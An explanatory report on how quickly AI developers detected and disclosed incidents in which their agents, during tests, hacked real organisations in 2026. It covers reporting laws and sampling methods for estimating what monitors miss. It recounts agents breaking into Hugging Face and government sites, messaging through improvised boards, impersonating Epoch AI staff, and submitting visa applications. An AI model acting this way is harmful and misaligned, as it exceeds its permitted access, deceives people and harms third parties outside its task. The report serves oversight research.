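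OpenAI was much quicker to pass on a later discovery. Its agents had also accessed a New South Wales government website in June, along with non-public historical data on bushfires. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says Reviewing Its Agents' Activity Costs Over $500,000 a Day* (2026), which relays the *Guardian*'s reporting, says that OpenAI found this on 29 September and informed the state after a 48-hour review. Notification took only a few days, but detection had taken at least three months, so the total delay was still longer for the state than it had been for the federal government.

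### When the first warning came

The attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, shows how hard it can be to date detection. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation that helped investigate, says that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on a hacking test on 8 July. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face. *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) dates the attack to 9–13 July. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and disclosed it in mid-July, and on 21 July OpenAI announced that its system was responsible.

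Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had earlier warnings. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, which staff traced to agents using an improvised message board to move through the network. The staff on duty decided that the test did not need to stop. About a month before, an internal team had seen an agent using the message board and other agents reaching the internet without permission.

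OpenAI's announcement came 12 days after the attack began, 24 days after the alert, and about eight weeks after the first observation. The alert came before the attack but concerned the same kind of behaviour, so a surveillance officer would count it as a signal that somebody noticed but did not recognise, which is a failure at the second of the three stages behind sensitivity.

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed only part of this period. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers 26 June to 13 July, so it starts one day before the alert and leaves out the observations in May. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* explains that the company at first saw the incident mainly as a security problem, and later understood that the agents had broken in to solve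 difficult tasks. The change matters because a security team and a team that studies agents' behaviour would search the logs for different things.

### Who found each incident

Anthropic announced on 30 July that its models had hacked three organisations during tests. It found these cases by reviewing more than 141,000 past test runs, but the review missed a fourth case, from January. The Indian Express' *OpenAI agents target obscure sites, Anthropic reveals 4th hacking incident* (2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed the fourth case on 9 September, more than seven months after it happened.

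Google's Gemini model hacked three companies in May. Google confirmed this on 18 September, after the *Wall Street Journal* asked about it. Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, say Google waited nearly two months to tell the public, which suggests it knew by late July.

The quickest detections came from people who were watching the affected systems at the time. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, noticed unusual data transfers from its own systems during a test on 28 July. According to Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents targeted real people and organisations during cyber tests*, agents had taken unsanctioned action on the internet in 10 of 122 runs.

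Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs difficult tests for AI models, caught a similar problem on its own website on 20 October. A testing company called Trajectory Labs had asked about 40 agents to find the official answers to problems that did not exist, and told them never to give up. According to TecnoAndroid's *Gemini*, Epoch noticed the agents probing its site and gave them a way to write to its staff. In three hours, the agents sent 487 messages, some under the names of real employees, and made 36,411 requests to a decoy address that Epoch had planted. Trajectory found the activity when it read the agents' transcripts and told Epoch the next morning. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* says that the agents accessed no private data. Both organisations published their accounts on 13 November, which no regulator required them to do, as Neely (2026) notes in *Incident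 reports as the practical AI regulator*.

Outsiders made some discoveries. Researchers led by the non-profit laboratory Transluce searched the public records of urlquery.net, a web security service, and the Portuguese web archive Arquivo.pt. *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) reports failed attempts to hack Library and Archives Canada on 28 May and 9 June. The researchers could not confidently attribute these attempts to OpenAI.

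| Incident (2026) | Date of event | Who found it | Published | Days from event to publication |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hugging Face | 9–13 July | Hugging Face | 21 July (OpenAI's account) | 12 |
| Epoch AI's website | 20 October | Epoch AI, then Trajectory Labs | 13 November | 24 |
| False tip to Philadelphia police | 18 July | Anthropic | 9 October | 83 |
| Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | OpenAI | 24 September | 98 |
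| New South Wales website | June | OpenAI | 2 October | 94–123 |
| Three companies hacked by Gemini | May | Unclear; Google confirmed it after a press inquiry | 18 September | 110–140 |
| Library and Archives Canada | 28 May and 9 June | Transluce | 30 September | 113–125 |
| Anthropic's fourth case | January | Anthropic, on second review | 9 September | 221–251 |

The median delay for these eight incidents is about 100 days. They are not a random sample. The median will probably rise as companies find older events, because a harm from early 2026 that nobody has noticed yet already has a longer delay than most in the table. Cable and colleagues traced agent activity back to at least 6 March, 201 days before they published their first findings.

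The table also shows that a search of old records comes too late to interrupt an incident. Hugging Face could cut off its attackers and Epoch could plant a decoy because both were watching while it was happening. By the time OpenAI found the Medicare breach, the most anyone could do for the portal was check what the agent had seen and close the gap it had used.

### Searching old logs

OpenAI found the Medicare breach in a review it began after the Hugging Face attack. This is active surveillance done late, because the company is searching its records months after the events. Such late searches can establish how much harm occurred and whom to tell, but they can rarely prevent the harm.

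The review covers about 50 petabytes (50 million gigabytes) of data. AI software flags suspicious material for people to examine, so nobody sees an incident that the software fails to flag. Reuters' *OpenAI alerts more than 100 groups about rogue AI agent activity* reported in early October that OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations and expected the work to take months. Many of the incidents were probably minor, since OpenAI says some involved models using internet access in unintended ways.

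A three-month review at more than $500,000 a day would cost over $45 million, or about $450,000 for each of the first 100 organisations. Kentucky's officials paid roughly $480 for each extra case of hepatitis A found. The comparison is unfair to OpenAI, which will find more cases and also learns how its agents behave. Still, it suggests that searching afterwards is an expensive substitute for monitoring agents while they run, and most smaller developers couldn't afford such a search.

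Anthropic's own search gives a rough idea of how well such reviews work. According to its assessment of the incidents, a first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude then reviewed them. The scan found all four known incidents and no others as serious. Anthropic's first review had found three of the four. Finding all four is encouraging, but by the arithmetic for seeded cases, it rules out only a sensitivity below about 47%. Even that is optimistic, because the engineers already knew what the four incidents looked like when they designed the scan.

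Outsiders' discoveries provide a better test because the company had no part in choosing them. An evaluator could take the events that Cable and colleagues found and traced to OpenAI, and count how many OpenAI had already identified on its own. The Indian Express reports that independent investigators linked OpenAI's agents to at least ten websites that the agents had used as message boards, and that the company had not disclosed this activity. OpenAI may still have found the activity internally, but only its own dated records could show whether it had.

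Reviews of this kind also distort trends. An analyst who counted incidents by publication date would see a surge in September and October 2026, though many of the events took place between March and July. Counting by event date fixes that, but after a batch of old cases is reported, a nowcast is still likely to overestimate how many more are to come, because its delay estimates would be based on a time when almost nobody was searching the logs.

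### Legal deadlines and thresholds

A legal deadline can shorten the interval from detection to notification, provided that the incident is serious enough for the law to cover it. These were the main rules and proposals at the end of November 2026:

| Regime | Status | Deadline for telling the authorities |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act | In force | "Without undue delay" |
| California, SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
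| New York, RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | 72 hours; also 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Illinois, SB 315 | From the start of 2027 | 72 hours |
| White House demand | Since October 2026 | Immediately |
| US AI Incident Reporting Act | Bill in Congress | 7 days from discovery |
| Australia | Under consideration | Not yet set |

In the European Union, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must report "serious incidents" to the AI Office. The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) sets specific deadlines, counted from when the company learns that its model was involved: two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harms.

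The two US state laws that take effect in 2027 use essentially the same definition of a critical safety incident as California's. New York's sets a high threshold. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) explains that the law defines a catastrophic risk as one where a single incident could kill or badly injure more than 50 people, or destroy property worth over $1 billion. Loss of control over a model and theft of its weights, the files that hold what it has learned, also count, but only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury.

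The Hugging Face attack killed and injured nobody. California officials said it did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a brief from the AI policy research organisation GovAI. Fischer and Presta say that none of the year's breakouts has clearly met the threshold. A state could therefore record full compliance with its reporting deadline and still receive no reports of incidents like these.

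The EU rules are less clear. OpenAI did report the attack to the AI Office, which judged the report insufficient and opened an investigation. Fischer and Presta doubt that the company had to report it, because the legal definition of a serious incident covers death or injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights and serious harm to property. The European Commission has said in non-binding guidance that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches.

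At first, US federal officials set no threshold or procedure for reporting AI incidents. In September, Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026) reported that the administration's plan for overseeing advanced models had no process for companies to report incidents publicly. In October, Anthropic disclosed that a model under test had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's real website, one in May and 19 in August. The White House's Super Intelligence Force then said that developers must disclose incidents immediately and repair any harm. A few days later, it put a defence official, Emil Michael, in charge of designing a reporting process (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). The demand for disclosure came with no stated penalties or means of checking compliance, according to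 UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*, which relays reports by Axios and the Anadolu Agency. The bill in Congress is more specific about what companies would report, including attempts by a model to evade oversight or resist being shut down. Under the bill, developers could file an initial report and add details later, according to Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*.

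Australia's government has accepted all 18 recommendations of a review it ordered after the Medicare breach. One is to consider mandatory notification within a fixed time, according to UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents*, citing the *Guardian*. Singapore has asked companies to share details immediately. OpenAI's chief of global affairs, Chris Lehane, replied that the company contacts an affected organisation once it is confident it has found something, and he did not commit to a timetable. Under that practice, a company asked to report immediately can still spend weeks on an internal investigation first. OpenAI has since apologised for finishing its inquiry into the Australian breach before sharing preliminary findings.

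When a reporting deadline starts matters as much as how many hours it allows. Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) explains that New York's 72 hours begin when a company determines that an incident has occurred, or learns of facts that make it reasonable to believe so. The second condition stops a company from delaying the deadline by keeping its investigation open. It is less clear whether that condition would cover something like OpenAI's alert of 27 June, because the staff on duty had the facts and judged them harmless.

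If these deadlines had applied to the Medicare breach, OpenAI would have missed New York's 72-hour deadline regardless of when in August it found the breach. It would have met California's 15-day deadline only if it found the breach on or after 26 August. Neither deadline would have covered the 44 to 74 days before detection. A deadline that runs from discovery gives companies a slight incentive not to search their logs, because the deadline may never start for a company that never searches.

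Once New York's law is in force, members of the public will be able to report suspected incidents to the state, but companies' own reports will be exempt from its public records law. People outside the government will therefore be unable to calculate how quickly companies report unless officials publish the dates when each incident happened, was discovered and was reported.

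## What measuring the detection of AI harms would require

Publishing those dates would show how quickly companies report the incidents they know about, but not what share of all incidents they know about. To measure that share, an evaluator needs a harm that people can count and a way to find cases without relying on the monitor.

### Asking a question that has a number for an answer

Mengesha and colleagues built their estimate of harmful chatbot conversations around a question with four parts: subject, opportunity, risk event and timeframe, or SORT. They took the idea from a format that doctors use to frame clinical questions. In the chatbot study, the parts were:

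| Part | Meaning | Chatbot study |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Subject | Who or what is at risk | Conversations between US users and chatbots |
| Opportunity | What exposes the subject to harm | The user seeks support about suicidal thoughts or self-harm |
| Risk event | The harm that the analyst counts | The chatbot encourages the thoughts or fails to discourage them |
| Timeframe | The period | A calendar year |

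The subject and opportunity define the exposure, about 12 million conversations in 2025, and the risk event defines the harm, about 4 million. Small changes in wording can change both numbers greatly. If the subject were people instead of conversations, a teenager who had 50 bad conversations would count once instead of 50 times. A question can also be too narrow. For example, if a search for teenagers' suicides finds few full matches but many similar cases involving adults, Mengesha and colleagues suggest widening the question.

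SORT addresses how many harms occurred. To measure how many of them a monitor detected, the evaluator also has to name the monitor and set a date by which cases must be recorded. For example, of the conversations in 2027 in which a chatbot encouraged a user's suicidal thoughts, what share had the company's safety team recorded by the end of March 2028? Without the cut-off date, the share would keep rising as late reports came in.

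Mengesha and colleagues rank the evidence for an answer in four tiers. Direct measurement by an authoritative source is best, followed by combinations of partial sources, then experts' estimates. In the last tier, the analyst declines to give a number. The chatbot estimate reached only the second tier because no public source had a direct count.

### Four stages from harm to record

An AI harm passes through the same three stages as a case of disease (noticing, recognising and reporting) and then a fourth, when the monitor records the report. Each stage needs its own denominator and usually its own kind of evidence:

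| Stage | Out of | How an evaluator could measure it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harm noticed | All harms | Review a random sample of conversations, decisions or people |
| AI's part recognised | Harms that somebody noticed | Have experts re-examine a sample of deaths, frauds or complaints |
| Report made | Harms that somebody linked to AI | Interview victims, or read companies' case files |
| Report recorded | Reports made | Plant reports, or compare senders' files with the monitor's |

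Detection fails at different stages for different harms. The victim of a voice-cloning scam knows the money is gone but may not know that software produced the voice. A chatbot user may follow bad advice and never think of the result as a harm, even though the whole exchange is in the company's logs.

Some evidence about the reporting stage comes from other products. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) cites a European Commission poll in which consumers who had had a problem with a product told the retailer or service provider 81% of the time, the manufacturer 26% of the time and a government agency 10% of the time. If people behave the same way with AI, a government scheme that depends on the public would receive reports of about a tenth of the harms that people had noticed and linked to AI. The company running the app would hear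 of many more, but if it bought the model from another developer, that developer might hear of few.

### Auditing a monitor's misses

Suppose a chatbot handles 10 million sessions in a month. The company's monitor flags 5,000 of them as harmful. Staff review all 5,000 and confirm 2,000, so the monitor's positive predictive value is 40%.

To estimate how many harmful sessions the monitor missed, reviewers draw 20,000 sessions at random from the 9,995,000 that it did not flag. They read them all and find four harmful ones. Then:

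missed sessions = 4 ÷ 20,000 × 9,995,000 ≈ 2,000

sensitivity = 2,000 ÷ (2,000 + 2,000) = 50%

This is close to the anchor-stream design, but the random sample only has to cover unflagged sessions, because staff have already read flagged ones.

Each harmful session in the sample stands for about 500 in the full month, so the estimate depends heavily on chance. A count of four gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.1 to 10.2 for the true average in samples of this size. That corresponds to between about 545 and 5,120 missed sessions in the month, and a sensitivity for the monitor of between 28% and 79%.

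*Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (Webber, 2012) describes the same difficulty for lawyers who use software to search a company's files for documents relevant to a lawsuit. In Webber's example, a search returns 1,000 relevant documents and misses 3,000, so its recall (sensitivity) is 25%. Reviewers who check 100 returned documents and 100 that were not returned will on average estimate 31%, because samples that happen to contain few missed documents raise the estimate by more than samples with many lower it. Webber also found that the usual plus-or-minus interval was often too narrow to include the true recall as frequently as it should.

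He also points out that people who check their own search have a perverse incentive to use a small sample, which lowers their risk of finding something they missed. In the chatbot audit, reviewers who read only 5,000 unflagged sessions would have a 37% chance of finding no harmful ones, and the company could then announce a sensitivity of 100%. But finding none in 5,000 is compatible with about 6,000 missed sessions, which would mean a sensitivity of 25%. Requiring companies to publish the lower end of the interval would remove the advantage, because a small sample would then make the monitor look worse.

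The audit can also estimate what share of harmful sessions reaches a public record. Suppose the company reports 100 of its 2,000 confirmed sessions to a regulator, which records 80 of them. The regulator's record then holds 80 of an estimated 4,000 harmful sessions, or 2%, with an interval of 1.1% to 3.1%. This 2% is an estimated detection probability for one kind of harm, on one company's service, in one month.

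### What a larger or better-aimed sample would buy

| Unflagged sessions that reviewers read | Harmful sessions found | Estimated sensitivity | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20,000 at random | 4 | 50% | 28% to 79% |
| 200,000 at random | 40 | 50% | 42% to 58% |
| 10,000 from the riskiest 5%, and 10,000 from the rest | 36 and 0 | 53% | roughly 30% to 60% |

Reading ten times as many sessions makes the interval about a third as wide. At two minutes per session, one reviewer would need more than 6,600 hours, or nearly four years of full-time work, to read the larger sample for a single month's audit.

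The third row shows the effect of using a risk score to choose which sessions to review. Suppose the riskiest 5% of unflagged sessions, about 500,000, contain 1,800 of the 2,000 harmful sessions that the monitor missed. Reviewers who read 10,000 of those 500,000 will find about 36 harmful sessions, each representing 50. This is much stronger evidence that the monitor misses many harmful sessions, so the upper end of the interval falls from 79% to around 60%.

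The lower end of the sensitivity range hardly moves, because finding nothing in 10,000 of the other 9.5 million sessions still allows for up to about 2,850 harmful ones among them. Lowering that limit to 500 would take a clean sample of about 57,000. The estimate is also fragile. There is roughly a one in five chance of finding at least one harmful session in the low-risk sample, and a single one would represent about 950 and cut the estimated sensitivity from 53% to 42%. Concentrating the sample on higher-risk sessions is clearly worthwhile, but it can't replace a broad search of the sessions that look harmless.

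### When reviewers make mistakes

These intervals assume that the reviewers are always right. For rare harms, even very careful reviewers may not be good enough. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, who measure harmful content on the image-sharing site Pinterest, give the formula:

measured rate = *r* × true rate + *f* × (1 − true rate)

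Here *r* is the share of harmful items that reviewers recognise and *f* is the share of harmless items that they wrongly call harmful.

In the chatbot audit, the measured rate was only 0.02%, so reviewers who misjudge just one harmless session in 10,000 would produce two of the four finds by mistake. The number of missed sessions would then be about 1,000, and the monitor's sensitivity 67% instead of 50%. The formula can be turned round to correct for such errors:

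true rate = (measured rate − *f*) ÷ (*r* − *f*)

But the evaluator has to know *f*, the share of harmless sessions that are wrongly flagged. Showing that it is below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 sessions known to be harmless, with none of them flagged.

Having three specialists independently examine each of the four sessions judged harmful would cost less. Overlooked harms are harder to deal with, since nobody re-reads the 19,996 sessions that reviewers judged harmless. If reviewers overlook the same share of harmful sessions among flagged and unflagged sessions, the estimated sensitivity stays the same. They will probably overlook a larger share among the unflagged sessions, where the harm is less obvious, and the estimate would then overstate the monitor's sensitivity. Planting some known harmful sessions in the sample would show how many reviewers overlook.

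### What social media companies already measure

The closest existing work is on social media. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, used to emphasise the share of removed hate speech that its software had found before any user reported it. This "proactive rate" rose from 23.6% to over 97%. Meta admitted in *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook* (2021) that the rate "doesn't tell us what we are missing". If Meta removed 100 hate speech posts, 97 of them found by software, and never found another 900, its proactive rate would be 97% and its sensitivity 10%.

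Meta now treats prevalence, the share of content views that were of content its rules forbid, as its most important measure. Reviewers label a random sample of views, with more drawn from places where violations are likely. Two people may label the same view, and a third settles any disagreement. For very rare violations, such as terrorist propaganda, Meta often finds too few examples to estimate the rate and gives only an upper limit. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* puts violent and graphic content at 0.20% to 0.21% of views on Facebook in the second quarter of 2026.

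YouTube has a similar measure, the violative view rate. Barnett, a statistician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, reviewed it for Google, which owns YouTube. *YouTube's Violative View Rate Methodology* (Barnett, 2021) reports a rate of 0.18% for the first quarter of 2021, with a margin of 0.01 percentage points. A classifier sorts videos into four risk levels, and videos without a score form a fifth group. YouTube samples thousands of views a day across the five groups and adjusts each group's share of the sample based on rates over the previous 90 days.

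Barnett tested the design on an invented population with a true rate of 0.2%. A day's sample of 4,000 views gave estimates with a standard deviation of 0.054 percentage points, and a simple random sample would have needed about 6,800 views to match that precision. This improvement is useful but modest, and YouTube gets most of its precision from reviewing hundreds of thousands of views every quarter.

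Pinterest samples each item with a probability that depends on its views and risk score, plus a small constant so that items without a score can still be drawn. An item with a one in 100 chance of selection then counts as 100 items, which stops the risk score from biasing the result. A language model labels the sample, and experts check its labels against their own. Dobi and colleagues say this is about 15 times faster than human review and less than a tenth of the cost, at comparable quality. Over more than a year of daily runs, prevalence has correlated only weakly with the violations that users reported and Pinterest confirmed, so user reports would have been a poor guide to how much harmful content people saw.

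None of these figures measures sensitivity, because prevalence covers only the harmful content that got through. Sensitivity also requires the amount the company stopped, in the same unit. Meta counts removals in pieces of content but prevalence in views, and a post that Meta removes before anyone sees it has no views. The calculation should be simpler for chatbots, because an evaluator can count both the sessions a monitor caught and those it missed.

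### OpenAI's estimates and surveys of users

OpenAI has come closest to publishing a prevalence for AI harms. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives these estimates:

| Possible sign in the conversation | Share of users active in a week | Share of messages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% (includes implicit signs) |
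| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

OpenAI warns that such conversations are so rare that small differences in measurement can change the numbers considerably, and that its estimates may change materially as its definitions and methods develop. It also says its software has to allow some false alarms to catch a useful share of cases. If the software wrongly flagged 0.03% of users for psychosis or mania, those errors would make up over 40% of the 0.07%. OpenAI gave no margin of error and did not publish the software's precision or recall.

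The weekly figures are also hard to convert into yearly ones. The yearly share would be 0.15% if the same people showed signs of suicidal intent every week, and 7.8% if they were different people each week. The true share must lie between the two, but OpenAI published nothing that would narrow the range.

These are estimates of distress among users, which is the opportunity in a SORT question. The risk event is a bad response from the chatbot, and for that OpenAI published only a relative figure, an estimated 65% fall in the rate of inadequate responses on suicide and self-harm. Without the starting rate, nobody outside the company can calculate how many conversations went badly. An audit that relied on one reviewer per session would also be unreliable, because the clinicians who rated responses for OpenAI agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time.

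Surveys can reach users of any company's chatbot. Mengesha and colleagues cite one from October 2025 in which 35% of US adults aged 18 to 49 said they used AI tools at least once a week for mental health support. In another, 52% of US teenagers regularly used AI companions, and 12% used them for emotional support. These figures measure exposure, like OpenAI's, but a survey could also ask people whether they had been harmed and whom they told.

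Surveys are better suited to common harms, such as attempted fraud, than to rare ones. If one person in 1,000 had suffered a particular harm in the past year, a survey of 10,000 people would find about ten victims. If one of the ten had reported it, the estimated reporting rate would be 10%, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.3% to 45%. And if one unharmed respondent in 1,000 ticked the wrong box, about half of the apparent victims would not have been harmed.

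### Harms outside the logs, and privacy inside them

An audit of chatbot sessions can find only harm that a reviewer can recognise in a session. If a fraudster asks a chatbot to write a friendly message from a grandson who needs money, the request may look innocent, and the victim never appears in the log. A suicide happens outside the chat, and reviewers reading the last session may not see how earlier ones contributed. Mengesha and colleagues note that in several well-publicised deaths, the users had confided in chatbots over thousands of messages.

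Sampling users instead of sessions and reading each user's whole history would partly solve the last problem. For fraud and suicide, an evaluator would still need a separate list of victims, for example from police or coroners' files.

Privacy is a more direct obstacle. Meta's prevalence figures exclude private conversations on Messenger and Instagram but still cover the places that account for more than 90% of views. Nearly all chatbot use is private conversation. In the audit above, reviewers read 20,000 sessions to find four harmful ones, or 5,000 for each missed case. Many of these conversations were about health, money or relationships.

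A company could ask users for permission, but refusals might bias the sample. It could remove names and places before review, which would protect users while keeping most of the evidence. It could also have a language model read the sample, as Pinterest does, and show people only the sessions the model marks as harmful, plus a small random sample as a check. This would cut the number of conversations people read by perhaps 95%. But the model might miss the same sessions as the monitor, especially if the same company built both, and the monitor would then look more sensitive than it is.

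### Who draws the sample

Developers hold the logs, and they have reasons to prefer a reassuring result. A company could choose a month with few harms, define harm narrowly or leave out a product. Outside reviews of social media companies' figures can leave much untested. Barnett called YouTube's method "thoroughly sensible and statistically sound", but Google paid for his review, he had no access to the underlying data, and he did not assess the classifier or the quality of the content reviewers' decisions. For rare harms, mistakes by content reviewers are probably the largest source of error.

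Meta's *Report of Management on the Internal Controls* (2022) comes with an outside accounting firm's opinion that the company's metrics for the last quarter of 2021 were fairly stated under criteria Meta had specified. An audit of this kind can catch arithmetic errors and missing records, but it can't show whether the criteria were the right ones.

An AI audit could avoid some of these weaknesses if outsiders made the choices that affect the result. A regulator could fix the case definition and the month in advance, obtain a list of session numbers without content, and choose the sample itself. Independent reviewers could then read those sessions on the company's premises to keep the conversations private. The company might still omit sessions from the list, but the regulator could compare the list's length with usage or billing records. An AI company might want to keep its absolute prevalence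 levels confidential, as Pinterest does for sensitive topics, but a detection probability reveals much less about the business than a count of harmful sessions.

Wei and Heim warn that regulators may avoid asking for incident reports if they expect the reports to reflect badly on their own work. In US aviation, the space agency NASA runs the main voluntary reporting scheme because it does not regulate airlines. The same reasoning supports giving AI audits to a body that neither built nor approved the systems.

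### Sensitivity that does not stay still

Publicity can change a monitor's sensitivity, as it does in disease surveillance, so an audit's result goes out of date. Changes in the law can have a similar effect. Wei and Heim cite research on US data breach laws, some of which exempted companies from reporting the theft of encrypted data. Companies also failed to report breaches in which the thieves had taken the encryption key. States that closed the loophole had 13.1% fewer consumer complaints about data breaches. A new law may therefore change both the number of reports and the number of harms, and we can't separate the two effects using the reports alone.

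A measured rate can also change because the way it is measured has changed. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) records a rise of about half in the share of Instagram views that were of adult nudity and sexual activity, from 0.06%–0.07% to 0.09%–0.11%. It attributes the apparent increase to better training for reviewers and changes in how they work. There was no sign that users were seeing more of this content.

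The remedy is to repeat the audit and, whenever the rules or reviewers change, to relabel part of an old sample under the new ones. The difference between the two sets of labels shows how much of an apparent trend comes from that change. Repeated audits can detect only fairly large shifts in sensitivity, however. With 200,000 unflagged sessions in each of two audits, sensitivity would have to differ by about 11 percentage points for the difference to be statistically significant. With 20,000 sessions in each, it would have to differ by about 35 points.

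### Which reporting rules would produce a measurement

Most proposals for AI incident reporting aim to bring in more reports. Wei and Heim studied reporting in nine US industries, including aviation, nuclear power and medicines, and describe seven design choices for a reporting scheme: its purpose, who sends and receives reports, the type of incident, how close to harm an event must come, whether reporting is compulsory, whether reporters are anonymous, and what happens afterwards. They argue that a scheme meant for learning usually needs different rules from one meant to hold companies to account, because people are less willing to report their own mistakes to someone who can fine them.

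Such choices can greatly affect the number of reports. NASA's aviation scheme has received more than two million since 1975. A similar scheme for US railways, also run by NASA, attracted only 23 of about 800 companies. Neither figure measures sensitivity, although the low participation shows that many railway incidents had no route into the scheme. Wei and Heim also cite an analysis that attributes 90% of the reports in a US database of drug and medical device problems to manufacturers, who must report by law. That figure does not show how many problems manufacturers failed to report.

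A study of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft estimated that 91% of them reached the US aviation regulator's reporting systems. One central system supplied most of the reports, and at least ten others contributed. Air traffic staff were the only source for 7% of the reports and added information to another 7% that other sources had also submitted. Researchers could use this kind of overlap to make a capture-recapture estimate. For AI, Wei and Heim suggest separate channels for users, employees and companies, which would produce overlapping lists as a by-product.

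GovAI's September 2026 brief makes seven recommendations, which it bases partly on the attack on Hugging Face. Several would mainly increase the number of reports, while others would preserve the evidence that an audit needs:

| Proposal | What it would add | Could it yield a detection probability? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Report near misses, and incidents in training, testing and internal use (GovAI) | Reports of events that current laws leave out | No |
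| Legal protection for early, candid reports (GovAI); anonymity for some reporters (Wei and Heim) | More willingness to report | No |
| Separate channels for different groups (Wei and Heim) | More reports, and overlapping lists | Only with independent lists |
| Independent investigation of serious incidents (GovAI) | Better facts about known cases | No, unless investigators also search for unreported ones |
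| Plans to fix failures, and sharing of lessons (GovAI) | Fewer repeated failures | No |
| More reliable attribution of agents' actions (GovAI) | Fewer losses at the recognition stage | Yes, if outsiders find cases and match them to companies' records |
| Rules on what data developers must keep (GovAI) | A full list of sessions to sample from | Yes, with a random audit |

Near misses are worth measuring because they are common, which makes detection rates easier to estimate. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and less than 1% caused major harm. An auditor could estimate fairly precisely what share of AI agents' attempts to leave their test environments a company had noticed. That share would not necessarily apply to agents that succeeded, or to completely different kinds of harm, but a company that missed half of the attempts could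 hardly claim to catch every success. OpenAI's search of its old logs would be a good place to try this, by checking a random sample of the material that its software had not flagged.

GovAI's list does not include a random audit. Wei and Heim mention audits that an authority may carry out after receiving a report, but these can't find cases that nobody reported. The European Union could add random audits to its existing rules. Mengesha and colleagues point out that the AI Act and its code of practice already require companies to monitor some AI systems after release, without specifying how to analyse the data. Officials could add a required sample size, a rule for choosing the sessions and a duty to publish the interval.

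Such a rule would be hardest on small developers. The precision of the estimate depends mainly on how many harmful sessions reviewers find, so a company with 100,000 sessions a month would need to read almost as many as a company with 10 million. For the smaller company, a sample of 20,000 would be a fifth of the month's sessions. Small companies could spread the sample over a year, or several could share one audit if their products and users were similar enough.
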